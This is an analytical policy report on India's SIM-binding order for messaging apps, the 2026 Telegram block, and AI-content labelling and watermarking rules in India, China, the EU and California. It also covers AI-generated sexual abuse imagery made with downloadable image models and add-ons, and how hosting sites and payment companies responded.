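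The telecom department thinks the way messaging apps check phone numbers helps the fraudsters. WhatsApp sends a one-time code to a new user's number, and after the user enters it, the app keeps working without the SIM card. A gang abroad can therefore keep using an Indian number long after the SIM is thrown away or deactivated, and police who trace the number find only a dead line.

On 28 November 2025 India's Department of Telecommunications ordered messaging services to adopt SIM binding, which means an app works only while the SIM card used to register is in the phone. *DOT’s directions for SIM binding for prevention of misuse of telecommunication identifiers* (2025) names eight services: WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Snapchat, Arattai, Sharechat, Josh and Jiochat. They had 90 days to comply. They also had to log users out of the web versions of their apps at least every six hours and make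 them reconnect by scanning a code with the phone. The department noted that Indian banking and payment apps already use similar checks.

Phone operating systems do not let ordinary apps read the SIM's unique identifier, so an app has to check the SIM indirectly. It can periodically check whether the SIM is present in the phone, or query the mobile network to find out whether the number is still active (Verghese, Gupta and Gupta, 2026, *India’s SIM-binding mandate*). The app must check at least once every 24 hours, according to *WhatsApp, Telegram users may face mandatory SIM binding from January 2027* (Gupta, 2026).

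Neither check is conclusive on its own. A modified app could misreport which SIM is in the phone. The network's response is harder to fake, but an active number could belong to a SIM in a drawer in Delhi while the account runs on a phone abroad.

### What SIM binding could achieve

Suppose a gang abroad pays a middleman in India to register 100 SIM cards and read out the codes that WhatsApp sends. At present the middleman can discard the cards afterwards. Under a strict version of the rule, he would have to send them abroad, and the gang would have to keep each one in a working phone. The department has said that the rule does not affect roaming users, so the accounts would still work. But the gang's costs would rise, and the mobile operator could see which foreign network each SIM was using, giving the police a lead.

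The SIM would still be registered to the middleman or to someone whose identity documents he had used. The rule also would not affect a fraudster who calls from a foreign number. It would not identify the first sender of a message, because it links an account to a SIM and does not record what the account sends.

The department justified the rule by citing cyberfraud losses of more than 228 billion rupees (about $2.7 billion) in 2024. This total includes every kind of cyberfraud and does not show how much depended on accounts whose SIM was missing. Without that figure, nobody can estimate how much money the rule would save. No service is known to have introduced the check under the order, so there are no results to measure.

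### Shared phones, travellers and legal authority

Although the rule is aimed at fraudsters, it applies to every user of these apps with an Indian number. In a survey by Cuts International, a think tank, about 86 per cent of users said that they let relatives use their phone or SIM for messaging. In 39 per cent of these cases, or about a third of all users surveyed, the owner of the SIM might not be nearby when the app asked for verification. A student whose account is registered to her father's SIM, for example, could lose access when he takes his phone to work. The survey also found that 80 per cent of consumers expected disruption, though expectations are weaker evidence than a trial.

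Travellers often replace their Indian SIM with a local one to avoid roaming charges, and their account would stop working unless the phone could hold both. On phones with two SIMs, the app also has to work out which one belongs to the account.

The legal objection resembles WhatsApp's argument against the tracing rule. The Broadband India Forum, an industry body whose members include Meta and Google, sent the department a senior lawyer's opinion in February 2026. The lawyer concluded that the order and the rules behind it exceeded the government's powers under the Telecommunications Act of 2023, according to Rediff's *Govt Extends SIM-Binding Deadline for WhatsApp, Telegram Till Dec 31* (2026). The forum represents companies that would have to pay for the change, but groups without that interest also objected. The Internet Society's Delhi chapter signed an open letter in January asking the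 department to consult the public and postpone the rule, according to the society's *Signature to Open Letter to DoT on SIM Binding Directive* (2026). The mobile operators' association supported tighter security.

Verghese and colleagues found no other country that requires messaging apps to check continuously for a SIM. They think preventing fraud is clearly a legitimate aim, but that the rule could fail the Puttaswamy privacy test if less intrusive measures would be enough. The rule intrudes on privacy less than tracing does, because WhatsApp already knows every user's number and the rule creates no record of messages. However, if apps check numbers with the mobile networks, the networks could learn who uses which app.

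### The December 2026 standoff

In April 2026 the government gave way on the deadline, moving it from February to 31 December. Unnamed officials also told the news agency PTI that the government had dropped the six-hour logout and would let services use AI to decide which web sessions looked risky. The change is not entirely clear, since EconoTimes' *India Sets Dec. 31, 2026, Deadline for Messaging App SIM Rules* (2026) found in October that official statements still contained conflicting instructions.

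Documents covered in Reuters' *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum* (2026) show that WhatsApp resisted the rules in private, though it did not publicly announce that it would refuse. At a meeting of the cyberfraud panel on 16 November, the telecom ministry said that "despite repeated reminders, WhatsApp has not implemented the directions". WhatsApp offered to apply the checks only to "high-risk users", whom it put at 3 to 4 per cent of its more than 500 million users in India. That would be at least 15 million people.

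The panel rejected the offer because WhatsApp's risk assessments might miss some kinds of fraud, and because it saw implications for national security. The panel has a point, since WhatsApp would choose whom to check and could keep the number low to avoid annoying its customers. But the offer would also have allowed a trial. If fraud reports fell among the accounts WhatsApp checked, the government would have had evidence for extending the rule, and if they did not, it could have spared more than 480 million people the inconvenience.

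The minutes also record that India's cybercrime centre has pressed WhatsApp for nearly two years to take a narrower measure and stop people from using police logos as profile pictures. Encryption does not prevent this, because WhatsApp can see profile pictures. It would have to check everyone's picture to find the logos, but only people using them would lose anything. WhatsApp told the panel that it silences calls from suspected scammers and uses AI to detect new tactics. The panel replied that it wanted results instead of assurances, and asked for a detailed report on the logos and SIM binding by 21 November.

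### Hiding phone numbers behind usernames

SIM binding makes a phone number a more reliable way to identify a user, but WhatsApp's usernames make the number harder to see. In July 2026, India's IT ministry gave WhatsApp three days to explain the feature and told it to halt the rollout until the government gave approval. The ministry feared that fraudsters would use usernames to impersonate officials or companies, according to SC Media's *India questions WhatsApp username feature over cyberattack fears* (2026).

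WhatsApp replied that it limits contact with strangers, blocks attempts to guess usernames and looks for patterns of impersonation. Police can still ask the company for the number behind a username. But a victim can no longer see that a caller who claims to be from the Delhi police has a foreign number, and a bank or phone company cannot match a username against its own records. Usernames also protect privacy, since a woman who joins a neighbourhood group no longer has to give her number to everyone in it.

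The Internet Freedom Foundation argued that the ministry had no clear legal basis for demanding approval. The ministry asked WhatsApp to stop because it predicted that usernames would increase impersonation, but nobody has published figures that show whether they do.

### A week without Telegram

The government had taken a much harsher measure in June 2026. More than two million people had sat India's entrance exam for medical and dental degrees on 3 May. After allegations that the paper had leaked, the National Testing Agency, which runs the exam, cancelled it and scheduled a new one for 21 June. The agency complained to the IT ministry that people were using Telegram to commit fraud connected with the exam.

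Telegram lets users edit messages after posting them, which makes it possible to fake an exam leak. A fraudster can post an innocent message before an exam and replace it with the real questions once they are public. The edited message seems to prove that he had the paper in advance, so he can sell "leaked" papers for the next exam. The government's lawyers cited this ability to make a message look older than it was.

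On 9 June the ministry gave Telegram a list of channels, accounts and bots. Telegram disabled 900 of the 1,300 links it received, but the government said the operators reopened under new names and their subscribers followed. On 16 June the ministry therefore ordered the block until 22 June, the day after the new exam, and the suspension of message editing until 30 June.

Telegram asked the Delhi High Court to cancel the order and lost three days later. The judge was Tejas Karia, who had argued WhatsApp's case against tracing before he joined the court. According to Nishith Desai Associates, Karia held that the government could block a whole app because the Information Technology Act allows it to block "information", which the Act defines broadly enough to include software. He found the order proportionate because it was temporary, the exam was close and Telegram's design made it easy for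 operators to return. He criticised features including its bots and its usernames, which let people communicate without exchanging phone numbers.

The law firm disputes both conclusions. It argues that an app is not information under the Act, because people send information through Telegram rather than sending Telegram itself, and because the Act refers separately to information and to the companies that carry it. It also argues that even a short block can be too broad. The Supreme Court had warned in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, an earlier case about internet shutdowns in Kashmir, against accepting a total block merely because narrower measures are technically difficult.

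The block affected all Telegram users in India, including those with no connection to the exam. Unlike the Brazilian blocks of WhatsApp, it was not meant to make a company hand over messages. Telegram told the government that users could get around it with a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. No published figures show how many users did so, how many moved to another app, or whether fraudsters took less money from candidates that week.

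### The narrower options in the Telegram case

Nishith Desai Associates list several measures that the court did not properly compare with the block. Telegram accounts, including those of people who control bots, are linked to phone numbers, and the company may also hold IP addresses and device details. The Delhi High Court had already ordered it to disclose information about channel operators in other cases, such as *Neetu Singh v. Telegram*. Investigators could also have followed the payments, since anyone selling a fake exam paper has to give buyers a bank account, wallet or payment code. Telegram could have banned every account held by the people running the channels.

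These options would have affected only suspects and their customers. They would have taken time, and they would not have caught everyone, because operators can use foreign numbers and borrowed bank accounts. The government could reasonably say that it had only five days between the order and the new exam, but the testing agency had reported the problem to the ministry on 21 May, a month before the exam.

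## Labels and hidden identifiers in AI-generated content

When deepfake videos of politicians circulated in India in late 2023, the government wanted WhatsApp to identify who first sent them. The rules it issued in February 2026 start with the tool that makes the video. A service that creates or alters such a file must put a mark in it so that people who find it later can learn that it came from AI and which system produced it. China, the European Union and California have similar rules.

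A provenance identifier is a mark or data field that shows which system made a file. Like the tag that Kamakoti wanted WhatsApp to attach to messages, it travels with the content and records where it came from. Kamakoti's tag held the sender's phone number, but a provenance identifier does not have to lead to a person.

### India and China

India's amendment took effect on 20 February 2026, ten days after the ministry published it, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*. It covers "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images and video that seem authentic but that AI has created or altered. Routine editing, translation and research material are exempt as long as they do not produce a false or misleading record, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated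 content, takedown timelines reduced*.

Services must not carry some AI-generated material, including anything that misrepresents a person or event in a way likely to deceive, according to the law firm JSA (2026). Other material needs an easily noticeable label or, for audio, a spoken notice at the start. Mondaq's *India's New Law Governing Synthetic Media* reports that a draft required labels to cover 10 per cent of the content, but the ministry dropped that figure after objections.

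To the extent technically feasible, the file must also carry permanent metadata or another provenance identifier showing which "computer resource" created or changed it. Services may not help users remove the label or the hidden data. Platforms with more than five million registered users must ask uploaders whether AI made the content and use technical tools to check the answer, according to Lexplosion, a legal technology company. A platform that fails to do so can lose its safe harbour, as WhatsApp could for defying the tracing rule.

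NDTV's *The Unerasable Mark* says the identifier's main purpose is traceability, so that investigators who find a fraudulent deepfake can see which AI system made it. The identifier therefore points to a system, and Mondaq takes "computer resource" to mean one belonging to the service, which would exclude a user's own laptop. It is unclear whether a system may put the same identifier in every file or must create a new one each time. If each file had its own identifier, a company that keeps records could look up the account behind a single picture.

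China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, according to a translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Before then, fake recordings of Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, had drawn more than 120 million views. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes how a cloned voice in the recordings complained about traffic jams and used vulgar insults.

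Chinese law distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit ones, which are stored in the file's data. A mandatory national standard sets the format of both, including the letters "AI" on a text or a distinctive rhythm in a recording, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Under Article 5 of the measures, the implicit label contains the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content, so it identifies both the company and the particular file.

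Platforms have to check these labels. If a platform finds an implicit label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-made. If it finds no label but the uploader declares that AI was involved, it must tell them that the content may be AI-made. If it finds neither a label nor a declaration but detects other traces of AI, it can describe the content as suspected AI-made content. In all three cases it adds its own name or code to the metadata to record that it distributed the file. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*.

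### The European Union and California

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, meaning those who put a generative system on the market, must mark its audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and give people a way to detect the mark. Anyone who uses a system professionally to make a deepfake must visibly disclose this, much as Brazil's electoral court requires of campaigns.

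The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt private individuals from the duty to label deepfakes, even if they post them on social media. Someone who puts a deepfake on a personal Christmas card does not have to label it, but the provider of the AI system still has to mark the file. Platforms that only carry other people's content have no duty under Article 50 to check for marks, although the Commission encourages them to preserve any marks.

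*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is a voluntary code that sets out how companies can show that they comply. For most images, audio and video, it requires signed metadata and an invisible watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect. The metadata must record whether AI made or altered the file. The names of the system and the company and the time of creation are optional, so a file can be marked as coming from AI without naming the system.

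California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to CalMatters, a news organisation. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires them to offer users a visible label for images, video and audio, and always to include a hidden one. The hidden label gives the provider, the system, the time and a unique identifier, as far as feasible.

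| | India | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 20 February 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Content | Audio, images, video | Text, audio, images, video, virtual scenes | Text, audio, images, video | Audio, images, video |
| Who must add the mark | Services that create or alter content | Services that generate content | Providers of generative systems | Providers with over a million monthly visitors or users |
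| What the hidden mark points to | The system | The company and the file | AI origin; system and company optional | The company, the system and the file |
| Who must check it | Platforms with over five million users | Platforms that distribute content | No platform | Large platforms, from January 2027 |

### How the marks work

Metadata is easy to edit, so a company needs a way to show that nobody has changed it. Suppose an image generator records "made by AI" in a file. The generator computes a hash of the image and the statement, then uses a secret key to produce a digital signature for that hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the image or the statement, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches.

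The most widely used format for such records is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that developed it. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that C2PA signatures reveal tampering but do not prevent the metadata from being removed. A platform can also accidentally delete the metadata when it processes a file. Without the metadata, the checking software cannot distinguish a genuine photograph from an AI image.

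A watermark is harder to separate from the content because it is part of the content. In an image, it can be a pattern of tiny changes across the pixels. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several suitable candidates. In one common method of watermarking text, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves at each step, and the software makes the model slightly favour one half. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can count how many tokens came from the favoured half.

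These should make up about 50 per cent of the tokens in ordinary text. If a text of 200 tokens contains 130 of them, that would occur by chance in only about one unmarked text in 75,000. A text of 40 tokens with the same proportion would contain 26, which would occur by chance in about one unmarked text in 25. Short texts are therefore harder to identify reliably, which is why the EU code does not require watermarks in text of fewer than 200 tokens.

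The code judges a detector mainly by how often it misses a mark and how often it reports one in a file that has none. Companies must measure both error rates on content of different lengths and subjects, including content their own systems did not produce. They must also test whether the marks survive common changes such as compression.

The code does not say how low the error rates must be. Until regulators and researchers agree on benchmarks, companies test their systems against internal ones, although market surveillance authorities can ask to see the documentation. Bontcheva and colleagues also allow companies to restrict detection tools for ordinary text to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because an unreliable result could mislead members of the public.

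### Why many flagged files can be genuine

A low false-alarm rate can still produce many wrong labels when few of the files came from AI. Suppose users upload a million images to a platform, and 20,000 of them (2 per cent) are AI-made and carry a watermark. A detector that finds 90 per cent of these and has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would correctly flag 18,000 images and wrongly flag 9,800 of the other 980,000. About 35 per cent of the 27,800 flagged images would not be from AI.

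The table shows how this changes with the share of AI images and the false-alarm rate. The detector still finds 90 per cent of the AI images in each case.

| AI-made images per million | False-alarm rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1% | 180,000 | 8,000 | 4% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 5% |
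| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |

A platform could reduce the harm by lowering the false-alarm rate, though a stricter detector usually misses more AI images. It could also check for signed metadata first, since a valid signature almost never appears by chance. The EU code requires companies to tell users, where feasible, whether a result came from metadata or a watermark.

The detector also works only on images that carry a watermark. If half of the 20,000 AI images came from models that add no watermark, it would find 9,000 instead of 18,000, and 52 per cent of the images it flagged would not be AI-generated. People might trust the 11,000 it missed more than before, because they would expect the platform to have labelled anything made with AI.

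### Marks on models that people run themselves

A published image model usually consists of weights, which turn a request into a picture, and a separate program that runs them. If the system adds a mark afterwards, the program does it. Whoever runs the program controls this step, as they would a filter outside the model, so a file made on a private computer carries a mark only if the owner uses software that adds one. The text watermark described above has the same weakness because it depends on the software that chooses each token from the options the model provides.

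A company can protect its secret signing key on its own servers, but a program that signs files on a user's laptop needs access to a key there. Anyone who extracted a shared key could sign any file in the company's name. The EU code therefore exempts systems that run locally from its rule on protecting keys, so a signature on a locally made file may prove little about its origin.

Researchers have tried to put the mark into the model's weights. In *GaussMark* (2025), Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin make a small random change to a language model's weights, which slightly affects the text it writes. Someone who knows the change can test whether a text came from the model. The method does not depend on which program runs the model. But in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues found that existing watermarks for open models did not survive the common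 changes people make to models after downloading them. Most of these people are adapting a model for ordinary purposes, so a mark can disappear even if nobody intends to remove it.

The first draft of the EU code suggested that publishers of open-weight models build marks into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final version only encourages model publishers to add watermarks at the model level. Those who release a model or system under an open-source licence also need not prohibit users from removing metadata marks, as long as the documentation says that users should leave them in place.

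The weaker wording follows from the law as well as the technology. The European Commission says that Article 50 covers complete AI systems, even free and open-source ones, but not a model published on its own as a component. Suppose a company publishes the weights of an image model, a volunteer writes a free program to run it, and a woman in Lyon uses both at home to make a fake photograph of her mayor. The company has no duty to mark the image, and the woman has no duty to label it because she is a private user. The volunteer may have to make the program add a mark, but cannot control what other people do with their copies of the program.

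The Indian and Chinese rules also make services responsible for adding marks, but platforms covered by them might still catch the photograph when she uploads it. If it carries no mark and she does not admit using AI, a platform would have to recognise it from other traces. Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that such forensic detection was not yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's requirements.

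### California's rule for sites that host models

California will try to regulate open models through the sites that distribute them. From 1 January 2027, a hosting site must not knowingly offer a generative AI system that does not add the required disclosures, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Hosting sites include websites and apps from which Californians can download a system's source code or weights, according to LexBlog. This gives the state a point of control even when a model's publisher is anonymous or abroad, which EU labelling law does not use.

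It is unclear how a site could apply the rule to weights alone. If the program that runs the model adds the disclosure, a site cannot tell from the weights whether users will run that program. A strict reading could make sites remove many ordinary image models, while a lenient one could let publishers comply by including a marking program that users need not use. It is also unclear whether the rule covers models from small developers, since the Act requires disclosures only from providers with more than a million monthly visitors or users.

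The penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), a summary of the amendment. TechInformed reports that each day counts as a separate violation for providers, large platforms and camera makers, but does not mention hosting sites. If the courts read the law this way, a site that keeps a prohibited model online for a year may face a much smaller penalty than a provider that leaves out its disclosures for the same period.

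### Who complies so far

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the EU code, and 103 of them had signed its section on marking, according to a list published by the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Black Forest Labs and Mistral, which publish some of their models' weights. Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion, and Hugging Face are not on the list. Signing is only a commitment, and companies can comply without signing, so the list cannot be used to tell whose files carry working marks.

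The best available audit predates the EU duty. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that 38 per cent had adequate machine-readable marks and 18 per cent had adequate visible labels for deepfakes. These figures are a baseline, but nobody is known to have repeated the test since the law took effect. Providers with older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so an audit before then would have included many systems not yet required to carry marks.

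Even when a system adds a mark, viewers may never learn about it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video containing signed metadata to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the video's description. The test used a single video, but it shows why China and India also placed duties on platforms. The EU relies on people to check files they doubt with a detection tool.

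As China's AI content labeling rules took effect, Zhipu AI's chatbot began displaying an "AI-generated" notice and adding a disclaimer to text that users copied, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). The AI developer DeepSeek and the video platform Douyin also introduced measures. Caixin's report does not give the share of AI content that carries a label or show whether fraud or misinformation has fallen.

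No fine under the EU or California marking rules is publicly known. The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. China's penalties are harder to count because authorities punish labelling violations under existing laws on the internet, telecommunications and public security. India's main sanction is the loss of safe harbour, which matters only when someone brings a claim or prosecution against the platform.

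### When an identifier leads to a user

None of the four laws requires a file to name the person who made it, but an identifier can still lead to that person if the company that issued it keeps records. Suppose a student in Kolkata uses a hosted image generator to make a picture of a minister asleep in parliament, and the file contains the number 48213. If the company has recorded which account received that number, the police can ask for the account's phone number and payment details. The labelling rule could therefore lead the police to whoever made the picture, while the tracing rule concerns only its first sender.

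According to Mondaq's *Regulation of AI-Generated/Deepfake Content and Synthetically Generated Information (SGI) in India*, the rules reduce anonymity for people who violate them. Each platform must also warn its users that it may disclose a violator's identity to the victim. A woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself has a strong reason to want that information, but a minister could try to use the same procedure to identify the person behind a caricature he dislikes.

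China's measures connect files to users more directly. Under Article 9, a service may provide content without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months. The file still contains an implicit label, and the reference number in that label could help the authorities find the record.

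The EU code gives users more protection. A company may choose to record its system's outputs to help identify them later, but it must limit how long it keeps the records and let users control what it stores. The code creates no general duty to keep users' requests. Companies must delete files that people submit to an online detection tool as soon as the check is complete, but may keep limited technical logs. California similarly forbids providers to keep personal provenance data from files that people submit to their detection tools.

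The government can fairly argue that hosted services already have their customers' account details, so an identifier only helps investigators find the right record. But the identifier also makes each picture searchable, as a hash database would make messages. This most exposes ordinary users of hosted services, who leave the marks in place. Someone planning a fraud can run an open-weight model on a private computer, and the file may contain no identifier.

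## Sexual abuse images made with downloadable image models

Someone who wants sexual images of a child, or of a colleague who never agreed to them, has a strong reason to avoid hosted models, because the provider can refuse the request and report the account. *Harm without limits* (2026) describes dark-web forums whose members warn each other that using hosted tools could reveal their identities. The report is by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material online and works to get it removed. Some of the forums ban anyone who uses hosted tools. Offenders on these forums prefer open models they can run on their own computers.

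### How a small add-on changes a general model

An image model learns from a vast number of captioned pictures which shapes and colours go with which words. It usually cannot draw a particular private person, because its training data included few or no pictures of her. Fine-tuning can add that ability. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), stores the change in a separate file and leaves the original model unchanged.

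A model's weights are arranged in large tables. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. LoRA leaves these unchanged and trains two thin tables, for example one of 1,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 1,000, which together hold 16,000 numbers. Multiplying the two gives a full-sized table of adjustments, which the software adds to the original. The add-on is less than 2 per cent of the size of the table it modifies, so it is quick to download and easy to share. Most add-ons have harmless purposes, such as imitating a style of drawing, but a few dozen photographs and a home computer can be enough to make one that reproduces a person's face.

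A user can download the general model and an add-on, perhaps from different sites, and then generate images offline. No company receives the requests, so none can refuse them. Stable Diffusion came with a filter against sexual images, but users could easily switch it off, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

Kamachee and colleagues compare two image models released four months apart in 2022. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data for DALL-E 2, ran the model on its own servers and checked both users' requests and the resulting images. Researchers found ways past some of these safeguards, but there is no evidence that people used the model on a large scale to make sexual images of individuals. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on web data that included sexual images, some of which showed child abuse, and published the model's weights.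 Modified versions became effective tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. The companies differed on both training data and access, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

A website can also run an open-weight model for its users. "Nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, require no skill to use. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found 1,102 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used image models advertised for prohibited or restricted purposes, and two companies that let customers run 3,930 such models over the internet. The operators of these services could refuse abusive requests, though some set up their services to fulfil them.

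### What the abuse figures count

In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) recorded 491 reports containing realistic AI-made images of child sexual abuse, according to its page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Those reports contained 8,029 files. The page gives a two-year total of 15,036 files, which implies about 7,000 in 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing AI-made abuse material | 193 | 491 |
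| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| All files | about 7,000 | 8,029 |

The number of videos rose sharply, but still images fell by about a third, and the total grew by only about 15 per cent. The IWF's analysts think some offenders moved from images to video after developers released several open video models in 2025. The totals also depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. AI-made still images were about 1 per cent of the 449,298 criminal images counted in the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, but AI-made videos were more likely than other videos to show the most severe abuse.

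The true numbers may be higher. According to the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the foundation's 2024 data classified a file as AI-made only if its source or metadata suggested this. An image that looks like a photograph and has lost its metadata would not be counted as AI-made. The foundation also cannot see files on private computers or in encrypted exchanges.

None of these counts separates images made on private computers from those made with hosted services. Some files carry metadata naming the model, software and add-ons, but offenders can remove it. The evidence that offenders prefer local models comes from forums that analysts read, so it may miss people who use a nudification app on a schoolmate and never visit such forums.

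Other official figures are broader still. Reports involving generative AI to the CyberTipline, the US clearing house's reporting service, rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, but these include grooming guides and nudification apps as well as abuse images. UK police make nearly 1,000 arrests a month for online child sexual abuse of all kinds, according to Henrys (2026), *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, but that figure does not separate out cases involving AI. In the first half of 2026, children in the UK used a confidential removal service to report 420 cases of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of these may have been made with ordinary image editing.

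### The Oxford study of deepfake models

Researchers can count published models more easily than images made in private. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected data on every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular model-hosting site. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such models, four-fifths of them LoRA add-ons. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each.

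Hawkins and colleagues then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of two families of open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They left out variants that few people used and checked the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96 per cent of these depicted women. Civitai hosted almost 1,900 of them and Hugging Face about 200. Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown. Civitai's rules prohibited sexual depictions of real people, but did not rule out models that could produce them as long as the sample images on the model's page were not sexual.

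Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted women, mostly actors and musicians. But more than 1,000 models had tags linking their subjects to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. A small number of people did much of the uploading. One account uploaded 975 models, almost 3 per cent of the total, which Civitai could have removed by dealing with that one user.

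The study shows how available these models were, but not how many abusive images people made with them. One download might produce thousands of images or none, and Hawkins and colleagues did not run the models, for ethical reasons. They also did not count models shared privately, where someone would be more likely to find one of a classmate or former partner. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and far fewer "nude", although they had reason to avoid words that might attract moderators.

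Civitai did more about models meant for making child sexual abuse images. It told Thorn, a child-protection organisation, that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload them and was removing five to ten a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed for photorealistic depictions of minors. A site can therefore enforce a rule at upload if it chooses to check.

### Payment companies press Civitai

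Civitai restricted depictions of real people before payment companies became involved, but it enforced its rules inconsistently. In August 2024 it banned users from offering money for such depictions. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 paid requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and found 323 for depictions of real people, including 289 for depictions of women. Such requests continued after the ban. Only 24 of the 323 involved openly sexual material, and 10 of those 24 lacked Civitai's notice that sexual images of real people were not allowed.

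In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content. It also stopped people from earning money on the site from depictions of real people and made such depictions harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes these changes to pressure from payment companies. The site lost its card processor the next month anyway, and from 23 May users could no longer pay by card for the site currency they spend on generating images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Also in May, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people, citing payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports.

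Payment companies had power over Civitai because it needed customers' money, but they had much less over the people who uploaded models. According to Hawkins and colleagues, users had tipped the makers of the "Celebrity" models only about $1,500 in total, so most uploaders had little income to lose. But some do run businesses. Wang and colleagues found one group that had advertised through 668 models and completed 914 paid commissions.

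The card companies' intervention did not require Civitai to identify anyone or keep records about its users. But it affected lawful adult content as well as abusive material, and users could not challenge the private companies' decision in court.

### Copies that survived the ban

Users had already downloaded many of the models that Civitai removed. In an organised effort, they put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Wang and colleagues observed a sudden move to an archive site on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The archive publishes no content policy, and it lists models and links to copies on other sites.

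Wang and colleagues searched eight sites and found 23,947 models advertised for uses that the main hosting sites prohibit or restrict. About 12 per cent were still available through the archive after their original site had banned them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the anonymous forum 4chan, found that nearly all the sexual models shared there came through one archive. Of these, 63 per cent had disappeared from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded.

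The two studies counted different sets of models. The first includes models that break rules on copyright or violence, many of which were never removed. The second covers models that forum users chose to share, and people might ask on a forum for exactly those models that have vanished from the main sites. The 63 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of what a determined user can still obtain than of how much banned material survives.

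Civitai's ban may still have deterred less determined users, but nobody is known to have repeated the Oxford count since then. Wang and colleagues found only 935 models advertised for depicting real people in 2026, compared with 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai alone at the end of 2024. However, they searched for words such as "nudify" and judged models by their descriptions, so their method could account for much of the difference. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) offers some evidence that sharing moved elsewhere. It found a brief rise in the sharing of tools on 4chan in July and August 2025, but this came two months after the ban, so it is hard to attribute to Civitai.

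The archive depends largely on files stored on other sites, which could still delete them. From January 2027, hosting sites will also have duties under California's labelling law, though labelling an image does not help a woman whose face appears in it.

### Removal duties and the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became US law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and gave them a year to set up a procedure for this. Both measures depend on somebody finding the image, and the Act does not prohibit owning a model that can make another one.

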